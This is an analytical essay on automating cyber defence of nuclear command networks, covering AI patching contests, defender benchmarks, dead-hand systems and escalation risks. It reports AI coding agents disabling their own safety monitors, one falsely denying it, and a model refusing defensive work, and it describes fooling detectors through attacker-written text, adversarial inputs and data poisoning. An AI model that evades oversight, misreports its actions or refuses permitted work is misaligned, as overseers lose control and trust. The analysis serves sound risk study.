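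The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25. The models behind these systems are now well over a year old, so systems using newer models would probably do better if the contest were repeated.

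The main weakness was that some patches looked right but were wrong. Even for teams with high accuracy, Zhang and colleagues found that 16 to 21 per cent of patches were wrong in substance. Two simpler AI patching tools that they tested themselves did worse. When experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check, they found that 38 to 46 per cent were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover, such as giving an image the wrong colours at its edges. A similar mistake in nuclear communications software might affect only one rare type of message and go unnoticed until someone sent one.

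Several of the systems also broke down. One program in the contest needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which may be why two of the leading teams' systems stopped scoring partway through. The winner finished almost 80 per cent ahead of second place, largely because its system kept working, and a system defending NC3 would have to keep working for years.

Most of these problems are manageable if the software is used before an attack. Engineers can run it on a copy of the code, review and test its patches, and install them during maintenance. This requires no split-second decisions and puts no working link at risk. This approach also fits the certification of nuclear systems, because a program that rewrote certified software on its own would leave officials with uncertified code.

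### Frontier models as defenders

General-purpose AI models can also investigate attacks, but the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that researchers have tested them less as defenders than as attackers. The models' scores as defenders vary greatly with how much guidance they get.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs of two staged attacks on a fictional company, along with search tools and 31 questions about the attacks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9 per cent of the points. The questions revealed much about what to look for, and for 23 of them the models also received context from earlier in the investigation. The test data have been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without opening the logs, presumably because the answers were in their training data. Doubling the budget of one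 model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

The study also found that Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, refused purely defensive work in 5 of its 93 runs because of its safety restrictions. A model that sometimes refuses such work is a poor fit for the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw Windows log records at a time and asked them to find the malicious events without any questions to guide them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attack technique, and none did. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes what seems to be a larger run of the same test,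 in which all 11 models failed. Simbian, which developed the test, sells security software.

Scores on other tests fall between these extremes. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, models answer questions about attacks recorded across many kinds of log, and the best model scored 0.606 out of 1. In *CTI-REALM*, models read threat reports and write rules to detect the threats, and the best of 16 scored 0.637. Microsoft has since reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did substantially better on that test.

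The 3.8 per cent figure dates from April 2026 and probably understates what the best models can do now, since several stronger ones have come out. The gap between guided and unguided work is still important for NC3, because defenders searching for an intruder who has hidden in a network for months have no list of questions to guide them. The tests also measured only whether models could find or explain an attack, and none let a model cut a link and then scored the consequences.

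### Deceiving the software

In all of these tests, the attacker more or less ignored the defender, whereas a state attacking NC3 would study the defender first. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, warn about *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker designs so that a trained model reliably gets them wrong. An attacker with a copy of the detector could alter a malicious program slightly, check whether the copy still flags it, and repeat until it doesn't. Avin and Amadae wrote that years of research had produced no robust defence against adversarial examples. They also describe how an attacker could use machine learning to study a network's normal traffic and then disguise malicious traffic to match.

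Automated defences that use language models have a further weakness, because they process text that the attacker may have written. An intruder can choose the name of a file or the contents of an error message, and could use either to claim that the machine is undergoing authorised maintenance. The model may treat the claim as a fact or as an instruction.

Attackers can also interfere earlier, by *poisoning* the data from which the software learns. One way is to change what counts as normal. Suppose a program raises an alarm if a machine sends 50 per cent more data in a week than its average over the previous four weeks. If an intruder increases the machine's traffic by 10 per cent every week, it will never be more than about 26 per cent above that average, so the alarm won't go off. After half a year the machine is sending almost twelve times as much data as at the start. Another way is for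 an insider or a supplier to add false examples to the training data that label any traffic carrying a hidden mark as harmless. The program then passes its tests, because the testers don't know about the mark.

Attackers can also trick a detector into reporting an intrusion that never happened. An attacker who wants to silence a transmitter might find it too hard to break into, but fairly easy to make it look compromised by influencing the data the detector receives. If the defence automatically isolates suspicious equipment, it will then silence the transmitter without the attacker ever having controlled it.

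These problems are worse in NC3 because there is so little data to train on. No state publishes logs of attacks on its nuclear command network, and few may exist even in secret. Developers would have to train the software on data from office networks or on simulated attacks of their own invention. *ARENA* (2026), a proposal for testing how well automated defenders transfer from one network to another, warns that an agent trained on one log format can miss an identical attack recorded in another. Much NC3 equipment is unusual or unique, so the software might have to handle formats that were rare or absent in its training data.

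### The components that must be trusted

Avin and Amadae's main objection is more basic and would apply even to a fairly good detector. Computer scientists call the parts of a system that enforce its security the *trusted computing base*. If one of those parts fails, the protection may fail too, so engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small and simple enough to check thoroughly.

For nuclear forces, Avin and Amadae base the trusted set on the always/never requirement, and they extend the "always" half to include detecting an attack that calls for a nuclear response. Any component whose failure could undermine this requirement belongs to the set.

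A program that only watches the network and reports to an analyst may not be critical to NC3, provided people have other ways to check what it reports. Once it can cut a link, it becomes critical, because its failure could stop an order. It is also one of the hardest components to check. Engineers can read a set of rules line by line, and for some kinds of code they can prove that certain errors are absent, but they cannot inspect a trained model's behaviour in the same way. Avin and Amadae therefore recommend keeping autonomy and machine learning out of NC3 altogether.

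Recent events at OpenAI show how a component with broad access can weaken the protection around it without any attacker. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company disclosed two cases from its internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

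OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider these cases its most severe.

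These were coding agents on an office network, and nobody had asked them to defend anything. But a defensive agent would need at least as much access, including to the logs and alarms that people use to check on it. The first case seems more instructive. If the agent treated the alerts as messages it was not supposed to send, then an ordinary instruction was enough to turn off a safeguard. An NC3 agent ordered to keep a link open at all costs might likewise disable the alarm that would have closed it. The false denial shows that operators can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, so they need a record that the agent cannot change.

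### How the defence could block a valid order

A false positive is probably most likely to interrupt a genuine order during a crisis. Suppose commanders put their forces on alert. Message traffic jumps, staff sign in at odd hours, and operators switch to backup equipment that they have seldom used outside exercises. A detector trained on peacetime activity flags dozens of anomalies. It classifies them as an attack on a relay station, isolates the station and begins to reinstall its software. When an order arrives a few minutes later, the station can't pass it on.

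Anomaly detection is especially likely to mistake a real launch order for a sign of attack, because such an order would be among the rarest events on the network. The software could learn from exercises, but an exercise may not resemble a real launch closely enough. Lindsay notes that networks change once fighting starts, which makes them harder to attack. The change also makes them harder to defend, since the defender's own wartime procedures will look abnormal to the software.

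NC3 has several routes for each order, so losing one relay may not matter. A fault that affects all the routes at once is more dangerous. Suppose there are three routes and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. Then suppose that the same defensive software guards all three, and that there is a one in 10,000 chance that it wrongly isolates them all at once, perhaps after a bad update. The chance of losing every route is now slightly more than one in 10,000, about a hundred times higher than before. The software would have to prevent many otherwise successful attacks to make up for that. Using different software on each route would reduce the problem, but there would be more programs to build, check and trust.

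### Narrow permissions, reversible actions and simple rules

Supporters of automation can accept most of these criticisms and respond by giving the software less power. *PocketAgents* (2026), for example, describes a system in which AI agents investigate an incident and submit their findings in a fixed format. A separate file, the manifest, lists the actions each agent may request, and each request has to pass a check before it takes effect. An attacker who fooled the model still could not make it take an action that isn't on the list.

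This would help with cases like those at OpenAI, as long as the list did not include changing the monitoring. It would help less with false positives, because the list might well include isolating a relay station. A rule that the software may never cut the last working route would prevent the most dangerous version of that mistake. Attackers who knew the rule could try to hide on that route, but people would then have to decide how to respond, as they probably should. The rules on nuclear systems should determine who sets and reviews such limits.

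Designers could also prefer actions that are easy to undo. The software might slow a suspicious connection before cutting it, or cut it for two minutes and then reconnect it unless an officer objects. On an office network, this makes most false positives harmless. It works less well in NC3 because reconnecting a link doesn't recover the lost time. With 15 minutes of warning, a five-minute isolation uses up a third of it. Wiping a machine is harder to undo and may destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in, and no safeguard at home can undo a hack-back.

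The most modest option is to use simple rules instead of learning. People can read the rules in advance and predict what the agent will do. Test results give this option some support. H-MARL Expert, which combines rules with learning, scored better than KEEP. AICA Challenge reports that only one team in a contest based on the NATO design submitted a machine-learning agent that met the requirements. That agent used language models to make decisions, but it relied on the organisers' hand-written agent to explore the network and scored only about as well as the hand-written one.

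An attacker who learns the rules can work around them. Rules may still suit NC3 better than an office network, because a launch network presumably carries a limited range of messages, in known formats, between known stations. Engineers could list what is allowed and have the software flag everything else. If the launch network also produced far fewer events than an office network, the same error rate would produce fewer false alarms. This advantage shrinks as modernisation connects more commercial satellites and general-purpose computers to the network.

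Avin and Amadae's proposals leave some room for automation. They would allow machine learning to monitor supply chains, civilian infrastructure and conventional intelligence systems, with stricter treatment for any that also serve nuclear forces. For NC3 itself, they recommend redundancy, isolation from other networks and formally verified code. If an attack gets through, they advise quarantining the affected part, switching to a backup and buying time. Fast software could carry out the first two steps, but Avin and Amadae would not let a learning system order the quarantine.

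## Does giving the system control of weapons add any protection?

A program can guard the network without any power over weapons. But supporters of giving it that power could argue that some military hardware would protect NC3 in ways that software on a server can't. An uncrewed aircraft might carry messages after the satellites fail. A weapon that needs no radio link could keep working when communications are jammed. And if retaliation is automatic, an attacker gains little by cutting leaders off from their forces.

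### Relay aircraft

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest keeping uncrewed aircraft in the air as "pseudo-satellites". If an enemy disrupted the real satellites, the aircraft would form a network to relay messages. Their main advantage is endurance. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80.

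Even an unreliable relay would be worth having. If the satellites had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a war and the aircraft a 50 per cent chance, the chance of losing both would be 5 per cent, provided the failures were independent. They would be less independent if the aircraft shared ground stations or encryption software with the satellites.

Autonomy is useful for a relay aircraft because a pilot who steers it through a satellite link loses control if the satellite is lost. The aircraft should therefore be able to hold its course and find neighbouring relays by itself. Neither task requires weapons, and arming the aircraft would not help it pass on messages.

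Weapons could help a relay aircraft survive an enemy's attempts to shoot it down. They can also protect NC3 on the ground, as supervised guns do when they defend a base against incoming missiles. But they protect against missiles and aircraft, not hackers. Arming the aircraft would also add weight, which shortens the time it can stay up, and would make a hijacking much worse. An intruder who took over an unarmed relay could block messages, but would find it hard to forge a launch order because crews check that orders are genuine. If the relay were armed, the intruder might also be able to open fire.

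Unarmed aircraft have risks too. An American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011 and gave the Iranian government access to sensitive technology, and a relay aircraft lost the same way might be carrying encryption equipment. Horowitz and colleagues also admit that many of their ideas for making NC3 more resilient are speculative. Still, unlike a weapon, a relay aircraft could replace a lost communications link.

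### Weapons that need no link

Ballistic missiles already fly without a communications link, so jamming can't stop them after launch. They steer by motion sensors, and sometimes by the stars, to targets that people chose beforehand. However well they fly by themselves, they still need a launch order, which jamming can block.

Russia's Poseidon, also called Status-6, has the same independence for much longer. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean without a crew. President Putin confirmed its existence in 2018 and described it as a response to American missile defences. The *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry it, was undergoing sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). The submarine can reportedly carry up to six of the torpedoes, and Putin has said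 that work on Poseidon would soon be finished, according to *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море* (Белкин, 2026).

Poseidon may not be an autonomous weapon in the American sense. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can choose its own targets. One Russian report suggested that it might use AI to evade the ships and aircraft hunting it, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route.

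Because of this independence, leaders may be unable to call the weapon back. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but it lands within about half an hour. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If two governments agreed to end a war on its first evening, a torpedo they couldn't recall would still arrive a day or two later.

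Russia could give the torpedo a receiver to obey a recall order. But radio travels badly through seawater, so the order might not get through, and the receiver would also give a hacker a way in. Without a receiver, the torpedo could still be hacked in other ways. Somebody could plant malicious code through maintenance equipment, and nobody would be on board to notice the weapon misbehaving and disconnect a part by hand. In the worst case, Horowitz and colleagues write, a third party could hijack one state's uncrewed nuclear weapon and attack another state with it, setting the two against each other. They think this is less likely than the other dangers.

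None of this protects NC3. A submarine crew must still receive an order before launching a Poseidon, and an enemy can block that order as easily as any other. Russia has reportedly developed a seabed launcher, which would presumably have no crew but would still need an order. The torpedo might make Russian leaders more confident that some of their weapons would get past American defences. Horowitz and colleagues expect even this effect to be small, because a torpedo can threaten only targets on or near the coast.

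A state could try to avoid having its attack order blocked by sending uncrewed nuclear weapons on patrol before a war. The weapons would need either to receive the order over a link that an enemy could jam or hack, or to follow a rule for when to attack without an order, like a dead hand system on a smaller scale.

### How Perimetr worked

The Soviet Union built the best-known dead hand. Boulanin and colleagues write that it deployed the system, Perimetr, in 1985. Perimetr began a retaliatory strike only if three conditions held. Let *A* mean that somebody has switched the system on, *D* that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil, and *L* that the link to the war room of the General Staff, the Soviet high command, still works. Then the system acts if

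*A* and *D* and not *L*.

If the link worked, the system treated the leaders as alive and in control, and did nothing. If the link was down, it treated them as dead and passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Horowitz and colleagues add details from interviews with former Soviet officers. Perimetr detected explosions with a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors, then waited between 15 minutes and an hour in case an order to halt arrived. If none came, the officers in the bunker would launch rockets that flew across the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos below. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) gives the number of officers as three.

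Perimetr was therefore only partly automatic and, as CSIS's *Bad Idea* points out, could not launch nuclear weapons by itself. But the officers' judgement was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Their task was to carry out the retaliation, and they would have been deep underground, out of touch with any superiors who could question it. They might have had little to go on except the sensor readings that had just triggered their authority to launch.

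Some former Soviet officials said that Perimetr never entered service, while others said that it was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. It may still exist, since a general who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it. Boulanin and colleagues could not determine whether the upgrades involved AI.

Moscow kept Perimetr secret, which is odd if its purpose was deterrence, because a threat can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to influence the Soviet Union's own leaders. Leaders may fire at the first ambiguous warning if they expect to lose the ability to retaliate, so a system they trust to retaliate in any case lets them wait.

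If an intruder planted a false missile attack in the warning system, leaders who trusted a dead hand such as Perimetr to retaliate could wait to see whether any missiles landed. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand as a protection against hackers. But leaders who trusted their submarines to survive could also wait, and submarines don't require anyone to hand over launch authority when a link fails.

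The United States never built an equivalent of Perimetr because it feared that a malfunction could cause a nuclear catastrophe. It did build similar signal rockets, which could broadcast a pre-recorded launch order if ordinary communications were down. So the signal rockets that made Perimetr's communications more robust did not depend on the part of the system that determined when retaliation should begin.

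### Three reasons for a lost link

Perimetr's designers wanted it to respond to a strike that had killed the leadership. The link to the General Staff could also fail for other reasons, including a cyberattack or a mistake by automated defence software.

| What happened | Detonation reported? | Link to the General Staff | What Perimetr would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy strike has killed the leaders | Yes, correctly | Lost | Pass launch authority to the bunker, as intended |
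| An intruder has cut the link and faked a detonation | Yes, falsely | Lost, though the leaders are alive | Pass launch authority to the bunker |
| The defender's own software has cut the link by mistake | No | Lost, though the leaders are alive | Nothing, unless the sensors also report a detonation |

In the *decapitating strike*, a dead hand makes retaliation possible even after the attacker has killed the leaders and cut the link. But an attacker who knew this beforehand would have a reason to attack the dead hand too, for instance by disabling its sensors or the command rockets. A dead hand is part of NC3, so it adds equipment to defend.

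In the *faked attack*, the system receives the same inputs as in the real one, so it does the same thing. An intruder would find it very hard to fool four kinds of sensor at many sites one by one, but might not have to if all their readings passed through one computer. The delay would give technicians time to repair the link, and the officers might find some other way to check, such as calling another base. If neither worked, a few people misled by the intruder would decide whether to start a nuclear war.

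The *mistaken disconnection* is less dangerous on its own, because Perimetr does nothing without a detonation. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes Perimetr more simply, with loss of contact with the leadership being enough to start a launch. If that description were right, a software fault alone could begin the process. The three-condition version is more detailed, seems more credible, and is considerably safer.

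Even so, a mistaken disconnection removes one of the conditions that hold the system back, and it may happen just when the sensors wrongly report a detonation. Suppose that on a given day of a crisis, the sensors have a one in 10,000 chance of making such a report, and the General Staff's link has a one in 100 chance of being down. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. Now suppose that the false report causes a burst of unusual network activity, and that half the time the defence software mistakes this for an intrusion and isolates the link. The chance of both rises to one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher.

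The detonation could also be real. One nuclear weapon might explode on a state's territory, and its leaders might survive and try to negotiate. If the damage to equipment and a surge in message traffic led the software to isolate the link, all of Perimetr's conditions would hold. Within an hour, the authority to launch would pass to officers who knew nothing about the negotiations, and the leaders couldn't use the isolated link to tell them to stop.

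In an ordinary command network, a lost link stops an order from getting through, which threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. With a dead hand, a lost link is also part of the trigger for a launch, so it threatens the "never" half too. This gives attackers less reason to cut communications to prevent a launch and more reason to cut them to cause one. The defenders' own mistakes also become more serious, because software that wrongly isolates a relay could help trigger a launch as well as delay a message.

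### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

The modern proposal for an American dead hand would remove some of Perimetr's safeguards. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new weapons leave the president too little time. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes, according to an engineer they quote.

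In their system, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. They say this would go well beyond Perimetr because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, without waiting for a nuclear explosion or a lost link.

Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when an attack seems imminent, or place missiles close to its rivals so that they too feel short of time and agree to negotiate. They concede that AI is "no panacea", and write that their main concern is the shrinking decision time rather than any particular solution.

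The paper mentions cyberattack only in passing, as something the network must withstand. It quotes Boulanin's view that machine learning could help protect command and control against such attacks, but that quotation is about software defending a network and doesn't support letting a machine launch missiles.

In the more detailed version they described in 2024, the system would have a manual mode, in which it suggests the response closest to what the president had chosen beforehand, and an automatic mode, in which it authorises that response itself. In a crisis the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and a person would step in unless all the algorithms agreed.

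This rule would catch some mistakes, particularly those due to a flaw in one algorithm. It helps less against false data, because an intruder who alters the readings before they reach the algorithms may cause all of them to agree on an attack that isn't happening. The rule also makes the system easier to stall. If each of three algorithms had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing a real attack, they would fail to agree in about 3 per cent of real attacks, and an intruder who could confuse one of them could cause that failure at will. The decision would then go back to a person with only minutes left, which is the problem the system is supposed to solve.

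An intruder faking an attack would also face fewer obstacles than with Perimetr. The intruder would not need to cut the link and, in automatic mode, would not need to persuade an officer in a bunker. The forged data would still have to match across satellites and radars, because Lowther and McGiffin want to keep the two-sensor check.

Other analysts responded quickly. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that the threat is new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than a ballistic missile, but over long distances it is slower, so leaders would have more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have been a real danger to Washington for decades.

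O'Brien also doubts that a machine could cope with the data. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed American sensors false information. Once fighting starts, the sensors and networks come under attack and some of the data stop arriving. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program they called the world champion at the board game Go. O'Brien replies that a Go player may hide a plan but can't hide the stones, whereas a computer in a war could not rely on its sensor data being real. This objection matters most for cyber defence, since an intruder would produce both false and missing data.

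Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, adds that no country has ever fought a nuclear war with missiles, so developers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks. He also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. The CSIS article says that AI could help defend against cyber intrusions, but that automatic launch is a different and much more dangerous use of it. The head of the Pentagon's AI centre was also sceptical of the proposal.

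O'Brien's alternatives are mobile command posts, spare communications equipment, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort. Britain's prime minister writes one of these letters to instruct each missile submarine's captain, who opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. Here too, lost communications are part of the trigger, because silence from home is one of the signs the captain looks for. But a hidden submarine can wait much longer than an hour and listen to many different broadcasts in the meantime, and hackers cannot alter the letter in the submarine's safe.

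### Do automated threats deter?

An automatic retaliation system protects communications only if it frightens people who might attack them. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is the most direct test of whether automated nuclear threats frighten anyone. It reports three survey experiments in Britain, all using a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO response. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement.

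In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read either the automated or the ordinary version of the threat. Those who read about the automated threat rated a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points more likely, and an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary threat. In both groups, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing Putin's red line.

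The wording may have strengthened these results, because one sentence said bluntly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and left that sentence out. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

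The third experiment, in October 2024, tested 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the other one. But they did not find it more believable, and put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects "meaningful but modest".

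None of the experiments tests cyber defence. In their scenario, the threat is meant to keep NATO's missiles and aircraft out of Estonia, and nobody attacks a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could break into an automated launch system, but they leave the deterrence of cyberattacks to later research. They suggest that automation might make a state's threat to answer a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons more believable. They say something similar about using a dead hand to deter an enemy from trying to kill the leaders and cut their communications.

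The results are hard to apply to hackers, even as a rough guide. The respondents knew who was making the threat, what would set it off and that the system was switched on. Real governments would have trouble proving that their system was on, since they are unlikely to show a rival the source code and would have a reason to bluff. An intruder in NC3 may also expect to remain undetected, and a spy who does not intend to cut the link might not think the threat applied. At most, the experiments lend some support to the idea that automation can make an open threat more effective, but they provide no evidence that it keeps anyone out of a network.

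### Which states would be most tempted?

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that are least sure of their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to take the risks of automation. Suppose a dead hand would raise one state's chance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack from 98 to 99 per cent, and another state's chance from 40 to 90 per cent. Both would have to accept the risk of an accidental launch, but the first would gain one percentage point and the second would gain 50.

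The United States resembles the first state. Its missile submarines at sea would probably survive an attack on Washington, which is why Horowitz thought in 2019 that the United States would not build a dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. That is true, but a dead hand doesn't stop incoming missiles either, so it can save lives only if it deters the attack.

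The second state might have few missiles, no submarines at sea and a capital close to its enemy. Its leaders might fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, as Chinese officials reportedly did when Horowitz and colleagues were writing. A regime that distrusts its own army might also want a machine, or a few loyal people with a machine, to control the weapons. A state losing a conventional war might be tempted to hand control to a machine to make its nuclear threats more believable.

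Such a state may also be among the least able to run a dead hand safely. With fewer sensors and fewer separate communication routes, it would have less data for checking an alarm, and an intruder or a software fault could more easily cut the last link. Its leaders may know this and still prefer the risk of an accident to the risk of being disarmed.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose that nuclear states make their forces better able to survive a first strike, because that weakens the defensive motive for automating. Cyberattacks could strengthen that motive. A government that finds an intruder in its command network has a new reason to doubt that its orders would get through, and therefore to want a system that can act without them.

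## How could an automated response cause unintended escalation?

A government that finds an intruder in its command network has to work out who it is and what they want. During a crisis it may have only minutes to do so, and software that handles the response may act before any official hears of the intrusion. The risk of escalation depends largely on where the software acts. Mistakenly disconnecting one of the state's own computers mostly harms that state, but another government could react if the software damages a computer abroad.

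### Spying or preparing to attack?

Much of the long reconnaissance that Lindsay described has to take place inside the target's network, where the intruders also leave themselves a way back in. American officers call this *operational preparation of the environment*. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) examine how this could affect a crisis between the United States and China. They point out that spies do many of the same things, so a defender often can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. The purpose can also change, because access that lets an intruder copy files often lets it wipe them too. The hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 may have started out as spies.

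Escalation could begin with one state planting a program in another's nuclear network for a defensive purpose, to get early notice of a launch. Months later, two military aircraft collide and a crisis follows. The second state searches its networks harder than usual and finds the program. Its analysts can't determine the program's purpose in time, so its leaders assume the worst and send their mobile missiles out of their bases. The first state sees the missiles moving and has to decide what that means.

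More skilled analysts might not be able to tell whether an intrusion into a warning network is preparation for an attack. If one intrusion in 20 is, and the others leave the same traces, an analyst who studies the traces will still put the chance at one in 20. Leaders might accept that risk in a quiet month. In a crisis they would think an attack more likely, perhaps one chance in three, and studying the traces would not lower that estimate.

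Even a state that felt sure an intruder in its command network was only spying would have reason to worry. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that the intruder might learn where the state's mobile missiles are, which would help an enemy destroy them. A state seldom finds out whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but when it discovers an intrusion, it knows that at least some of its cyber defences have failed.

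American plans have given Russia and China particular reason for suspicion. In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) reports that Pentagon officials were considering cyberattacks to disable enemy missiles before launch. Such attacks would almost certainly require breaking into the missile systems in advance. Futter thinks it highly unlikely that the United States would try to disarm a major nuclear power this way, but he expects Russia and China to find the possibility hard to dismiss.

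Spying can also do damage by accident. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, said that the agency tried to hack a major Syrian internet router in 2012 and broke it by mistake. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the error temporarily cut off internet access in Syria. If an intruder broke a nuclear relay station in the same way, its owner would have trouble believing that the intruder had only meant to spy.

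Automated defence makes a defender more likely to find an intruder's program, including during a crisis. The defender may not know whether the program is meant for spying or sabotage, but this matters less if the software only removes it, since removal is a sensible response to either. It matters much more when the response is a threat or a counterattack.

### Satellites and networks with two jobs

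*Entanglement* is the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for both nuclear and conventional operations. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect conventional as well as nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. Acton writes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has such dual-use delivery systems, and that nuclear and conventional systems may connect in their command networks.

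In a conventional war, one side might attack such a satellite network to help its ordinary forces. The other side would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and its leaders may conclude that the enemy is preparing for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this *misinterpreted warning*. It could affect even a state that doesn't fear losing all its weapons, such as the United States, which is fairly confident that its submarines would survive. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton describes a further danger, the *damage-limitation window*. A state that is losing its warning and command systems may feel it has only a short time left to limit the damage from an enemy's nuclear attack.

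Cyber operations can also hit nuclear systems by accident, because malware that one state plants in a conventional network may spread into a nuclear one. Planners can estimate how likely a bomb is to miss and hit the building next door, but they need a good map of the enemy's network connections to predict where malware will spread. They also usually can't test the malware on the real target, because the enemy could see the attack and fix the flaw.

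An automated response could cause escalation even when there has been no attack. Acton expects operators in a crisis to be tempted to blame hackers for an ordinary breakdown, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. Automated defence creates more failures that operators may misread in this way. When the software isolates a satellite terminal, officers elsewhere see only that the data have stopped. Unless somebody tells them why, they may mistake their own side's precaution for the start of an enemy attack.

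### Firing back

Cutting off an infected machine leaves the intruder free to try again. A hack-back is tempting because it could disable the server the intruder is using.

Since at least 2012, American policy has distinguished defensive steps inside one's own network from "Defensive Cyber Effects Operations", which affect an adversary's computers. Buchanan and Cunningham describe the secret directive that made this distinction, which President Obama signed that year and Snowden later leaked. It required the president to approve any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States. President Trump gave commanders more freedom in a 2018 memorandum, which was still classified when Buchanan and Cunningham were writing. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to publish a new cyber strategy that officials said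 would emphasise offensive operations and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*), though that emphasis doesn't mean that any program may fire back by itself.

A hack-back can hit the wrong party, because intruders usually work through other people's computers. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said that they "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. Officials had time to correct that mistake, but an automated system might have retaliated immediately.

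Small error rates also add up over a crisis. If a program correctly identifies a computer's owner 98 per cent of the time and counterattacks 50 times, the chance that it hits at least one wrong party is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

Even a hack-back that hits the right party can do unexpected harm if it reaches *the adversary's own NC3*. The intruder's server might, for example, also carry missile-warning data. The defender's software has data only on the traffic between that server and its own network, which reveals very little about what else the server does. If the hack-back stops the warning data, the adversary loses part of its nuclear warning to a rival's attack and has no way to know that the attack was automated.

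### What is known about MonsterMind

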